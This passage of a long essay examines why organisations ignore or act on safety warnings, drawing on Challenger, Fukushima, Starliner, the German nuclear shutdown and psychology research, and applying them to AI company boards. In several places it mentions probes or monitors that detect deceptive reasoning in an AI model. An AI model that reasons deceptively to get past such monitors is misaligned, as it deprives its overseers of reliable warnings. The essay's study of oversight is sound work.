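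Both 2025 rulings, however, favoured the executives. In March the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro on criminal charges of negligence, which are harder to prove than a civil claim. In June the Tokyo High Court overturned the ¥13.3 trillion award. The executives had argued that the risk was unpredictable and the studies not credible, according to the Taipei Times (2025), and the court agreed that they could not have foreseen the disaster. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* reports that the court's decision centred on the same 2002 assessment that the lower court had found reliable.

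If judges can disagree about this after years of argument, an executive who decides alone that a warning is premature may well reach a different answer than his board would have. The legal test, whether executives should have foreseen the disaster, is also stricter than the one a prudent board would apply. A board that compares expected losses may have good reason to move some generators because of a 2% risk.

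### Getting warnings through

Giving safety staff direct access to the board removes some of the people who can block a warning. In the earlier example, cutting the chain from four people to two raises the share of warnings that get through from 41% to 64%. None of the experiments above tested direct access, so the case for it rests mostly on this kind of reasoning and on histories such as Fukushima. Direct access would also bring the board more false alarms, and it may not change the decision. TEPCO's directors might have agreed with Muto if he had asked them.

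There is somewhat better evidence for protecting people who report, although legal protection covers only part of the problem. A ban on dismissal addresses retaliation, which 22.5% of the interviewees in Milliken and colleagues' study mentioned, but not the labels and damaged relationships that more of them feared. Anonymous reporting might help with those fears if Bond and Anderson are right about image, but in a small research team the finding itself may reveal who made it. The quarter who thought speaking up was useless would need to see that earlier warnings had had an effect.

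Outside reviewers have less to lose from bad news, because the fault is not theirs. The results from Park and colleagues suggest that this makes reporting easier, though they tested an employee reporting on a supplier, not the reverse. An outside review can also delay action. Before the Fukushima accident, TEPCO referred its estimate to an outside engineering society, which gave the company a reason to wait, and its board did not discuss the estimate in the meantime. An outside review is more likely to help if the board receives the original warning when the review begins and sets a deadline for its own decision, whether or not the reviewers have finished.

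## Why do decision-makers who have heard the warning carry on?

On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle, advised against launching *Challenger* the next morning. Managers at both organisations discussed the advice for more than two hours and went ahead. The shuttle exploded 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard. The mum effect cannot explain the managers' decision, because the engineers had told them plainly what they feared.

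### The launch decision

The fullest record is the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, which quotes testimony that most of the main participants gave within weeks of the accident. Each booster had several segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. On earlier flights, gas had sometimes burned away part of a ring (erosion) or leaked past it (blow-by). Cold rubber is stiffer and moves into place more slowly, so the engineers worried that gas would get past the first ring before it sealed, and that by then the second might not seal either. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal specialists, compared a cold O-ring to a brick being pushed into a crack, and a warm one to a sponge.

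The forecast for launch time was 26°F. On the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, the O-rings had been at 53°F, and engineers who later took those boosters apart found soot "black just like coal" between the rings. In a first call, at 5.45 pm, Thiokol suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, took this as a recommendation to delay, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed looking into.

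The main call began at 8.45 pm. Boisjoly went through the evidence, and when NASA staff asked him to quantify his concern, he said he didn't have the data to do so. Someone pointed out that a launch at 75°F had also suffered blow-by. Boisjoly replied that the damage on the cold flight had been much worse. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then gave the company's recommendation not to launch below 53°F.

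NASA's managers objected strongly. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, argued that the new data did not change the existing reasoning for flying the shuttle. By his own account, he also complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it, and that the rule might delay the launch until April. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said the recommendation appalled him. But he also said he would not launch against the contractor's advice, and Lovingood had already told Reinartz much the same. So Thiokol could have stopped the launch that night by repeating its recommendation.

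Instead its managers asked for five minutes to talk privately, and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, made their case again, with a sketch of the joint and photographs of the soot, and gave up when they saw nobody was listening. The managers raised a point in favour of launching that had not come across clearly on the call. In tests, O-rings had still sealed after engineers cut pieces an eighth of an inch deep out of them. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, then said it was time for a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision. Boisjoly recalled that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching.

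At about 11 pm Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching. It acknowledged that the cold was a concern but called the data inconclusive. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing with the NASA managers beside him. He told them he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry.

The witnesses disagree about how hard NASA pushed. McDonald testified to the Rogers Commission that NASA directed Thiokol to reassess its data, but Mulloy denied this and said Thiokol had asked for the break. Mason said Hardy's remark made little difference to him. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position at Marshall's urging, and against its engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer".

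The most senior officials never heard about the argument. Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, at about 11.30 pm to discuss bad weather where ships would recover the boosters. He did not mention the O-rings because he considered that issue resolved at his level. (The political scientist C. F. Larry Heimann has analysed how NASA's layers of approval affected its errors.) Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched if he had known. That may be true, although few officials would have said anything else a month after the deaths. Earlier that evening, the managers who did hear the warning had also seemed likely to respect a contractor's refusal.

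### Who had to prove what

Lund explained his change of mind to the commission. He said Thiokol had always had to defend its view that the boosters were ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He said he should have noticed the reversal but did not. Boisjoly quoted a colleague who had left the meeting with the same impression.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose engineers can show only that the chance of disaster is between 2% and 30%. A body that launches only on proof that the risk is below 1% will wait, while one that waits only on proof that the risk is above 50% will launch, though they may agree completely about the evidence. If a launch can wait until the weather improves, the loss from stopping (*C*) is tiny compared with the loss from a catastrophe (*L*), so the threshold for stopping is low and weak evidence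 of danger should be enough. Asking engineers to prove that the seals would fail raised the threshold from a few per cent to nearly 100%.

No engineer could have met that standard honestly. Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that he could not have proved that the seals would fail, since they held in five of the six joints of that type on the two boosters. An engineer could truthfully say that cold seals fail too often, but not that they always fail, and to someone who has asked for proof, that sounds like an admission of doubt.

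The same thing happened the next morning over a separate hazard. Ice had formed on the launch tower overnight, and Rockwell, which built the orbiter that carried the crew, could not predict where it would go when the engines fired. Rocco Petrone, who headed Rockwell's shuttle division, told his staff to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it was unsafe to launch. But at the 9 am meeting, his vice president told NASA only that Rockwell could not assure it was safe to fly. NASA's director of shuttle engineering did not take this as an objection because it did not sound like Rockwell's usual ones. Aldrich recalled that nobody from Rockwell had asked him to stop the launch.

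The commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous and decided that the ice had not caused the accident, but it criticised NASA for apparently expecting Rockwell to prove that a launch was unsafe. Largely different managers dealt with the ice, so Mulloy's and Hardy's irritation was probably not the only reason the burden of proof had been reversed the previous night. This may simply happen once a countdown is running, because everyone then needs a reason to stop it.

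Mulloy's complaint about April also shows how people on a call can disagree about the size of *C* without realising it. Waiting for a warmer afternoon would mean a short delay, but a permanent rule against launching below 53°F could lose NASA many winter launch days, and Mulloy treated Thiokol's recommendation as a rule. An AI company's board could face the same confusion. A researcher who asks it to pause one training run because a probe has detected signs of deception may expect a two-week delay, while the directors wonder whether they will have to stop every run in which a probe detects such signs.

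### The flights they left out

The engineers could have made a stronger case with data they already had. When the participants discussed temperature, they compared only the flights with O-ring damage, which had taken place at 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. That is why the 75°F flight was an effective reply to Boisjoly. But a comparison of damaged flights cannot show whether damage is more common in the cold, because it leaves out the warm flights without damage. Studies of disasters have the same flaw when they leave out the warnings that institutions heeded. Statistics teachers at the University of Waterloo use the episode to teach the danger of judging a trend from part of the data.

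Engineers had data on the joints from 23 earlier launches. Sorted by temperature, they look like this.

| O-ring temperature | Launches | Launches with damage to these joints |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 250. In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of an event changes with a variable such as temperature, and combined the result with an assessment of how damage could lead to disaster. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, the temperature at Challenger's launch, compared with about 2% at 60°F.

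Waiting for a 60°F day would therefore have removed about 11 percentage points of risk. Under the expected-loss rule, waiting is worthwhile if the delay does less than 11% as much harm as losing the shuttle and its crew. It is hard to imagine a delay of days or even weeks doing that much harm.

The 13% estimate is less certain than the table. Nobody had launched a shuttle below 53°F, so the estimate extends a trend 22 degrees beyond the data, and the statisticians already knew to examine temperature. They acknowledged considerable uncertainty. But the managers did not need a precise figure to see that all four of the coldest launches had suffered damage. It is impossible to know whether this would have persuaded them. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes NASA's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis and quotes the agency's former head of reliability as saying, "Statistics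 don't count for anything". So Boisjoly's listeners had asked him for the kind of number that NASA rarely produced or trusted.

### How a fault becomes routine

The managers also judged the warning against years of flying with damaged seals. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, relies particularly on the work of the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who published a book on the launch ten years later. She found what she called the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a known anomaly as routine because nothing terrible has yet followed from it.

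In her account, the same sequence kept repeating. A flight or a test produced a sign of danger, such as a burned O-ring. Officials acknowledged that the risk might be higher than they had thought. Engineers studied the damage and found a reason to consider it tolerable, usually that the ring could lose much more material and still seal. Managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Its safe return then became part of the evidence for accepting the next burned ring. Each decision differed only slightly from the previous one, and the people who made it followed the rules.

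The Rogers Commission's evidence largely fits this description. Its chapter on the history of the joint says that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the fault, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as "an acceptable flight risk". Aldrich later searched the paperwork for flight readiness reviews, the meetings at which NASA certified each shuttle as fit to fly. The paperwork for one 1984 review gave measurements of the erosion and recorded limited concern. The paperwork for a review in early 1985 referred back to that analysis. Later papers noted only that erosion had recurred and was not of concern. The booster project did not log the erosion as an anomaly, so it never sent Aldrich's office the reports that an anomaly would have required.

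NASA had a procedure that should have interrupted the sequence. In July 1985, after engineers found erosion on a second, backup ring, the booster project placed a launch constraint on the shuttle, meaning it should not fly until someone had dealt with the problem. Mulloy imposed the constraint, but he also had the power to waive it, and he did so for six flights in a row. Neither Aldrich nor his superior knew the constraint existed.

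Even Boisjoly had accepted some of the damage. He told the commission that tests had given him a "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions. If the first ring failed within about the first sixth of a second of ignition, the backup ring would probably seal. On 27 January, he was alarmed that the cold might delay the first ring past that point. The managers cited the backup ring as a reason to launch, although NASA had formally classified the joint since 1982 as having no backup and being able to destroy the vehicle if it failed.

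NASA found Thiokol's initial advice not to launch surprising partly because the company's managers had signed papers for more than a year saying that O-ring erosion was acceptable. Joseph Kilminster, who read out the final recommendation to launch, had signed the certificate for *Challenger*'s boosters on 9 January without mentioning O-rings. If Thiokol had treated the damage as a serious fault all along, a warning that cold would make it worse would have needed little defence.

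### Did the managers knowingly gamble?

The rival explanation is that the managers understood the danger and took the risk because of the schedule. NASA had promised far more flights than it was achieving, and the Rogers Commission devoted a chapter of its report to "Pressures on the System". Mulloy's remark about April referred openly to the schedule. Boisjoly believed his managers at Thiokol were under great pressure to launch, and the company had a valuable contract to protect.

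But some evidence is hard to reconcile with a deliberate gamble. Earlier on the day of the teleconference, 27 January, NASA had called off a launch because of crosswinds. If it had been willing to risk seven lives to keep to its schedule, it would presumably have been more willing to launch in the wind. Hardy said he would not overrule Thiokol, and Mulloy defended his reasoning to the commission as technically sound. The managers also had little to gain personally from such a gamble, since the whole country would see it if it failed.

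Vaughan argued that pressure to fly had become part of how NASA's staff thought about risk, so nobody had to choose consciously between the schedule and the crew. That seems the better account of the years before the launch, when dozens of people accepted the damage and few objected. It is less convincing about the final half hour at Thiokol, which ordinary commercial pressure explains quite well. The temperature that night was well outside anything the company had accepted, and its engineers had recognised this and objected, but four managers overruled them after an important customer complained.

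What would help depends on which account is right. If managers gamble, a governing body can make them bear more of the losses or take the decision away from them. If they have gradually come to see a fault as normal, threats will do little, because they sincerely believe the system is safe. Someone who took no part in the earlier decisions may be more useful, especially if they review all the anomalies together. In AI development, a monitor might flag deceptive reasoning a few times a week. If each flag has a plausible innocent explanation, staff may come to see flags as normal long before anyone has confirmed the explanations.

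NASA still had this habit after the *Challenger* accident. In 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch, and the damage destroyed the shuttle as it returned to Earth. Foam had broken off on many earlier flights, and managers had come to regard this as a maintenance problem.

### Surviving by luck

A safe flight with a burned O-ring was a near miss. Near misses should be useful because they reveal a danger without a disaster. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that organisations often learn the wrong lesson from them because people classify them as successes.

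In one study, students and people who worked for NASA or its contractors read about a project manager's decisions and rated the manager. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and escaped failure only by luck in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both significantly differently from the manager whose mission failed. An organisation that judges people this way gives its managers little reason to report how close they came to disaster.

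The next experiments tested whether near misses change what people do. Participants operated a simulated planetary rover and had to decide whether to keep driving. They were given estimates of how likely bad conditions were to damage its wheels. Everyone saw the same failure data, but the screenshots Dillon and Tinsley published with the article show that only one group also read a paragraph about an earlier near miss. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option.

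Dillon and Tinsley found that people with near-miss information felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Lowering it could be reasonable, since surviving a danger of unknown size is evidence that the danger is smaller, but they considered this explanation and found that it did not fit well. A governing body that asks its managers for a probability could therefore misjudge how they will behave. Two managers may both report a 10% risk, and the one who has already survived it twice may be much more willing to accept it.

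It is also easy to overstate the value of a good record. If each shuttle flight had a 2% chance of ending in disaster, there would still be a 62% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. If the risk were 1%, the chance would be 79%. NASA's record before *Challenger* was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one. The record was stronger evidence against very high risks, but only in the conditions in which the shuttle had flown, and none of those flights took place near 31°F.

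How a near miss is described affects how people respond to it. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) reproduces the abstract of later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, in which people took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen. *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article from AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, explains the distinction as one between resilience and vulnerability. People who were told that good precautions had prevented an accident (resilience) took fewer precautions next time. Those who were told that only luck had prevented it (vulnerability) took about as many as people who had heard of no near miss, so the frank description removed the false reassurance without making people more careful. AIHA calls this research "unequivocal", which is too strong for findings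 that come mainly from one small group of researchers.

Leaders may be able to help staff recognise near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports on a study of anomalies during NASA's unmanned missions between 1989 and 2010. Staff were more likely to recognise an anomaly as a near miss when the agency's leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed the importance of the project. The second result is slightly surprising, because managers badly want to finish important projects. The study compared different periods at one agency, so other changes over the same period could explain part of the pattern. Recognising a near miss also doesn't ensure that an agency will stop, since the shuttle kept flying after NASA's booster engineers knew that its O-rings were burning.

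### Putting in more after bad news

Near misses let people carry on because the news seems good, but people sometimes put more into a project even when they know the news is bad. Researchers call this escalation of commitment. In the classic demonstration, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked 240 business students to act as the financial head of a struggling company. Half of them chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research and development, and the other half heard that a predecessor had chosen. All of them then learned how the chosen division had performed over the following five years, and split another $20 million between the two.

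| Who made the first choice | The chosen division then did well | The chosen division then did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The student | $9.2 million | $13.1 million |
| A predecessor | $8.4 million | $9.4 million |

The table shows the average amount that students gave to the division that had received the first investment. An even split would have been $10 million. Some of the difference between the two columns could be sensible, as a failing division may need more money. But need cannot explain why, in the right-hand column, students who had chosen the failing division gave it almost $4 million more than those who had not, because both groups had the same information about it. The students who had chosen it appear to have been trying to prove themselves right.

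No student risked a job or real money, and a single experiment on undergraduates would be a poor basis for predicting what a board would do. But many researchers have since studied the same behaviour, and David Sleesman and colleagues combined their results statistically in a meta-analysis, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012). People were more likely to persist when they had been responsible for the original decision, when they had already spent a lot, and when persisting served their own interests better than their organisation's. They were less likely to persist when they had information about what else they could do with the money.

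All three factors that encourage persistence would normally be present at an AI company. The executives who hear an alarming alignment finding have usually approved the model, spent heavily on it and tied their reputations to it. A regulator or newly appointed director has inherited someone else's choice, as some of Staw's students did, and so is better placed to stop a failing programme, but will usually know less about it.

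*Challenger* is only a partial example. Thiokol's managers had defended the joint for years, and refusing to launch would have made their earlier approvals look careless. This may have influenced them, but nobody put more money into a failing project that night, and wanting to please NASA would have led them to the same decision.

### What makes people change course

Staw also looked for ways to reverse the effect. In an experiment he published with Itamar Simonson in 1992, students who had made a disappointing investment decided how much more to spend. Three things reduced their commitment: a minimum target, fixed in advance, that the investment had to reach for the policy to continue; an assurance that a poor result would not reflect badly on them; and being told that others would judge how they made the decision, whatever its outcome. Being judged this way would also have helped Dillon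 and Tinsley's project managers, because a reviewer who examines a manager's decisions can tell whether the manager was careful or lucky.

Mark Keil and Daniel Robey studied real projects in *Turning Around Troubled Software Projects* (1999) by interviewing auditors who had seen companies abandon or redirect failing systems. Change often began with people who had no stake in the original decision, such as new managers, internal auditors or outside consultants. It was also easier when there was a visible alternative, because those in charge could then present the decision as a move to something better. This evidence comes from auditors' recollections, which may exaggerate how much auditors helped. But it agrees with the experiments, where people persisted less if they had not made the first choice or were reminded of other options.

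### Bringing Starliner home empty

In August 2024 NASA faced another decision about a spacecraft with an uncertain fault, and this time it chose the cautious option. In June, Boeing's Starliner capsule had carried two astronauts to the International Space Station for a planned stay of about eight days. It was the capsule's first flight with a crew. On the way it leaked helium and five of its manoeuvring thrusters stopped working, although four recovered. Engineers spent the summer testing thrusters on the ground and in orbit but could not agree on how they would perform on the way home. Boeing maintained that the capsule was safe enough to carry the crew, but on 24 August NASA announced that Starliner would return empty.

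As in 1986, a contractor had a great deal of money and prestige at stake, the fault had appeared on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and nobody could prove that the spacecraft would fail. The lack of proof had favoured the launch in 1986, but in 2024 NASA treated its inability to predict the thrusters' behaviour as a reason to keep the crew off the capsule. Bill Nelson, NASA's head, cited *Challenger* and *Columbia* when he explained the decision.

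NASA's circumstances had changed as well as its attitude. Since 2014 it had paid both Boeing and SpaceX to develop capsules, partly so that it would not depend on one supplier, and SpaceX's Dragon was already flying crews. NASA could leave two seats empty on the next Dragon and use them to bring Wilmore and Williams home. The astronauts were also fairly safe where they were. The managers had weeks to argue, rather than one evening, and the officials at the top of the agency took part in the final review. Waiting kept the astronauts from getting home until March 2025 and publicly humiliated Boeing, but this harm was small compared with the possible loss of two lives.

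We cannot tell from one case how much each of these differences mattered, but the spare spacecraft probably mattered a great deal. If Starliner had been the only way home, NASA might well have put the crew aboard at the same estimated risk, and perhaps rightly. Starliner landed safely in New Mexico in September, so the astronauts would probably have survived the trip. That does not make NASA's decision a mistake, and the same is true of any halt over a low probability of danger.

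NASA's own investigation, published in February 2026, was much more critical of how the agency had reached the decision. It classified the flight as a Type A mishap, the agency's most serious category, and found faults in leadership and decision-making as well as in the thrusters. Arguments about how to bring the crew home had become heated and unprofessional, and the wish to see Starliner succeed had affected officials' judgement. Jared Isaacman, by then head of NASA, said the leadership failures troubled him more than the hardware. The agency therefore stopped despite some of the same pressures it had faced in 1986, at a time when it had another way to get its astronauts home.

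## What does fear do to the decision?

People often mix up three claims about fear and threat: that fear makes people avoid risk, that fear makes them avoid information, and that threat makes organisations rigid. The expectation that a sufficiently alarming finding would frighten a governing body into stopping depends on the first claim, but each predicts different behaviour. A board that avoids risk would halt the programme. A board that avoids information might never commission the test that would settle the question, and a rigid board would probably keep to its existing plan under tighter control from the top.

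### Fear, anger and risk

Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but Lerner and Keltner found in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) that they have opposite effects on how people judge risk. Fearful people made pessimistic estimates and cautious choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and took more risks. This was true whether people were habitually fearful or angry or the researchers had made them so. Lerner and Keltner argue that this is because angry people tend to feel certain about what is happening and able to control it, while frightened people tend to feel neither.

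After the attacks of 11 September 2001, researchers tested the effects of fear and anger outside the laboratory. They used news clips that pilot tests had shown to cause mainly fear or mainly anger, as one of them explained in Schneier's *Security Perception* (2008). *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) found that, in a representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88, fear raised people's estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions. Anger did the opposite, although angry people also supported tougher government policies, according to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003). An angry minister might therefore act forcefully against an AI company without being especially worried about its model.

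The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003) reports a survey in which people put their own chance of being directly affected by terrorism in the next year at 20%, and the average American's at 48%. The two estimates cannot both be right, because the average American's risk is the average of everyone's own risk. Directors may similarly believe that AI companies in general are taking a serious risk while their own is much safer.

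Across many experiments, fear has a fairly small effect on caution. *The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 results from 9,544 people and found an average correlation of 0.22 between fear and caution, measured as either fewer risky choices or higher estimates of risk. Squaring that figure suggests that fear accounts for roughly 5% of the differences in people's caution. Fear went with significantly more caution in 76 results and significantly less in four, while the other 56 were inconclusive.

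| Kind of study | Results | Average correlation of fear with caution |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically anxious people | 19 | 0.33 |
| Natural anxiety in other people | 65 | 0.16 |
| Fear that researchers induced | 52 | 0.15 |
| Real rewards at stake | 42 | 0.30 |
| No real rewards | 94 | 0.16 |
| Choice described in terms of gains | 32 | 0.23 |
| Choice described in terms of losses | 5 | −0.05 |

The stronger effect with real rewards suggests that fear would matter somewhat more in a boardroom than in a hypothetical exercise. The last row suggests the reverse. It rests on only five results, and its difference from the row above may be due to chance. But a governing body often faces a choice between losses, and people will often gamble to avoid a certain loss, such as the one a halt would bring.

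Frightening people more did not reliably make them more cautious. Across 53 comparisons, Wake and colleagues found no significant relationship between how much more afraid one group was than another and how much more cautious it was. A safety team may therefore gain little by making its presentation more frightening. Appointing nervous directors probably wouldn't help much either, since *Trait Anxiety and Domain-Specific Risk Taking* (Hurd, Price and De Jesus, 2024) found a correlation of only −0.04 between people's habitual anxiety and the risks they reported taking.

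Fear does not always reduce risk-taking. Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez (2012), in *Emotion, Decision, and Risk*, found that frightened volunteers were more cautious than angry ones when they bet on lotteries, but less cautious when the outcome depended on another person's choice. In *Relief from incidental fear evokes exuberant risk taking*, volunteers who expected an electric shock were not clearly more cautious than usual, but they took more risks once the threat had passed. A board that is frightened and then hears that a quick fix has worked might be more willing to proceed than it was before the scare.

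Researchers have tried to explain such exceptions by how close people feel to the danger, with confusing results. In the first study in *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All*, fear was associated with caution among people who did not habitually distance themselves from events. In the second, it was associated with caution among people who took a distanced view of the scenarios, which seems to be the opposite. In the third, neither fear nor distance changed people's preference for risk.

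Worry may affect how people use evidence as well as how cautious they are. In *The impact of pandemic-related worry on cognitive functioning and risk-taking*, da Silva Castanheira, Sharp and Otto (2021) tested 1,517 people in the United States early in the Covid-19 pandemic. More worried participants processed information more slowly, but their choices in a gambling task followed the stated odds more closely. If worried directors are similar, they might struggle with a long technical argument and respond better to a plain probability. Researchers may be unable to give one when an alignment finding is disputed.

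Most of this research has a serious limitation as a guide to boards. Wake and colleagues studied fear unrelated to the choice, such as that caused by a film clip shown before a gamble. A director's fear would come from the matter the board was deciding, and would last for weeks.

### Choosing not to know

People sometimes deal with fear by refusing to look. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, call this active avoidance if the person knows the information exists and would decline it even if it were free. One study they review offered people tests for two incurable herpes viruses. Five per cent gave up $10 to avoid learning whether they had the milder virus, and 16% did so for the one most of them considered more serious. In a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV, 18% of those who had taken a test never came back for the result. Of these, 23%,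 or about 4% of everyone tested, said they were afraid to get it.

So most people want to know, though the minority who don't seems to grow as the possible news gets worse. Avoidance may be more common in business decisions than these figures suggest, because Golman and colleagues report that managers often avoid hearing arguments against a decision they have provisionally made. An AI company's executives could do this without refusing to read anything, by approving a narrower test or asking to receive the results after the release date.

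People can also receive bad news and give it too little weight. In another experiment that Golman and colleagues describe, volunteers named a price for a bet that paid out if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 was red. They knew only the minimum and maximum number of red balls. They offered more after learning that the minimum was higher than they had thought, but did not change their offers after learning that the maximum was lower. Directors who thought like this would become more confident after a clean test, but would not lose confidence after an alarming one.

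Ignorance can be useful, too. Golman and colleagues note that it lets people act selfishly, or fail to act, with an easier conscience. It might also protect a director in court. The Japanese judges who considered TEPCO's handling of its 2008 tsunami estimate asked whether the executives could have foreseen the disaster. A director who expects that question has some reason not to learn too much about the risks. Courts can weaken this incentive by penalising directors who failed to ask about risks.

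### Fear with a remedy attached

Public health campaigns often try to frighten people into giving up smoking or going for a test. *Appealing to Fear*, a meta-analysis by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), found that such messages generally work. It found no circumstances in which they backfired, although critics say they make people stop listening. Across 248 samples, the average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who saw a frightening message was more persuaded than about 61% of those who saw a milder message or none.

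The evidence suggests that fear is more likely to lead to action when people think they can do something effective about the danger. Many psychologists make the stronger claim that it leads to action only then. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis, frightening messages had an effect of 0.43 when they said that the recommended action would work or that the audience could manage it, and 0.21 when they said neither. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) separated these two kinds of reassurance. The effect was 0.35 for messages that said the action would work and 0.18 for those that didn't. It was almost the same whether messages told people that they were capable of the action (0.29) or not (0.31).

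Fear had about twice the effect when it came with a remedy, but still had some effect without one. This comparison is mostly between studies, which may differ in other ways. Only one experiment in Bigsby and Albarracín's collection varied the two kinds of reassurance independently. About half the samples were of 18- to 22-year-olds, and most of the messages were about health. A student who agrees to get a vaccine gives up much less than a board that stops work on its main product.

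Even so, the result gives a safety team reason to bring a workable plan along with its warning, as the researchers in *AI 2027* did when they proposed going back to Agent-3. The team would need to use the plan to persuade the board that a halt would reduce the danger. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that frightening messages had a larger effect when they recommended a single action (0.43) than repeated ones (0.21), so it may be easier to frighten a board into ordering a pause than into keeping up expensive precautions for years.

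### When organisations feel threatened

In 1981 Barry Staw, whose experiment on failing investments appears in the previous section, published a theory of threat rigidity with Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton. They argued that under threat, people, groups and organisations all take in less information, centralise control and fall back on what they know how to do. This helps when the threat is familiar, as when a fire crew does what it has practised, but is dangerous when the situation is new. An AI company has had the most practice at training models, so it may respond to a crisis by training the next one.

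Later tests have supported parts of the theory. In 1985 Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly reported that teams of business students running simulated companies used less information under threat, as the theory predicts, but that power did not become more concentrated. In 2001 Prithviraj Chattopadhyay, William Glick and George Huber reported that real firms tended to turn inwards when a threat reduced their control over events, but looked outwards for new opportunities when they expected to lose money or other resources.

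In Clark Gilbert's 2005 study of newspapers, the threat of internet competition persuaded companies to spend heavily on digital publishing. But it also made them more rigid about their routines, and they tended to reproduce the printed paper online. A frightened AI company could similarly give its safety team a much larger budget while continuing to train models in the same way and on the same schedule.

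Most experiments on fear tested individuals, usually students, and groups or experienced officials may not react the same way. In a 1991 study of naval trainees, James Driskell and Eduardo Salas found that stress made people more receptive to what their partners told them, which is the opposite of what threat rigidity would suggest. Experience in office does not seem to prevent ordinary errors, however. In a study published in 2018, Lior Sheffer, Peter Loewen and colleagues gave standard decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were more inclined than ordinary citizens to persist with a failing policy, and their choices depended heavily on whether the problem mentioned gains or losses. That study did not test the effects of fear, and because researchers can't easily frighten a real cabinet, we need to look at actual cases.

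### Germany shuts its oldest reactors

Germany's government halted a large part of its nuclear industry within days of an accident in Japan. On 14 March 2011, three days after the tsunami struck Fukushima Daiichi, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended her government's recent extension of the operating lives of Germany's 17 reactors. The next day, she and the leaders of the states with nuclear plants announced that the seven oldest would shut for three months. An eighth, Krümmel, was already out of service. None of the eight reopened, and on 30 June parliament voted 513 to 79 to close the other nine by the end of 2022.

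The government acted before it had any new evidence about its own reactors. Its Reactor Safety Commission reported in May, two months after the order, that German plants were better protected than Fukushima Daiichi against flooding and loss of power. Some of the older ones had not been shown to withstand the crash of even a small aircraft, but officials had known about this kind of weakness for years. The commission did not call for immediate closures.

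Merkel, who trained as a physicist, told parliament in June that Fukushima had changed her view of nuclear power. She had accepted the remaining risk because she did not believe such an accident would happen in an advanced country with high safety standards. The accident was a legitimate reason to raise her estimate of the danger, but probably not by much, since Germany does not have tsunamis like Japan's.

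Merkel's government also faced a state election in Baden-Württemberg on 27 March, 12 days after the shutdown order. Her party had governed the state since 1953, and four of Germany's 17 reactors were there. According to leaked minutes, the economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, told industrialists that the coming elections were putting pressure on politicians and that decisions were therefore not always rational. He said the minutes had misreported him. Merkel's party lost power there anyway, and Germany got its first Green state premier.

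The election cannot be the whole explanation, because the government could have reopened the reactors afterwards and instead closed them permanently. The older anti-nuclear movement matters more to that decision. In 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned nuclear plant at Wyhl, also in Baden-Württemberg, and the plant was never built. The Greens entered the federal parliament in 1983, and as part of a later government they helped to pass a law in 2002 that would have closed every reactor by the early 2020s. Merkel's coalition had weakened that law only in the autumn of 2010, against strong opposition. On 12 March 2011, tens of thousands of people formed a human chain from the Neckarwestheim nuclear plant to Stuttgart, in a protest that the organisers had planned before the earthquake.

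When the accident happened, Germany already had a policy for closing its reactors, which two large parties and most of the public supported. Ministers only had to return to roughly the old timetable. Nuclear power supplied about 22% of Germany's electricity in 2010, and the country had plenty of coal and gas plants and good grid connections to its neighbours to replace it. Closing the eight reactors caused no blackouts, and two of them had hardly run since faults in 2007.

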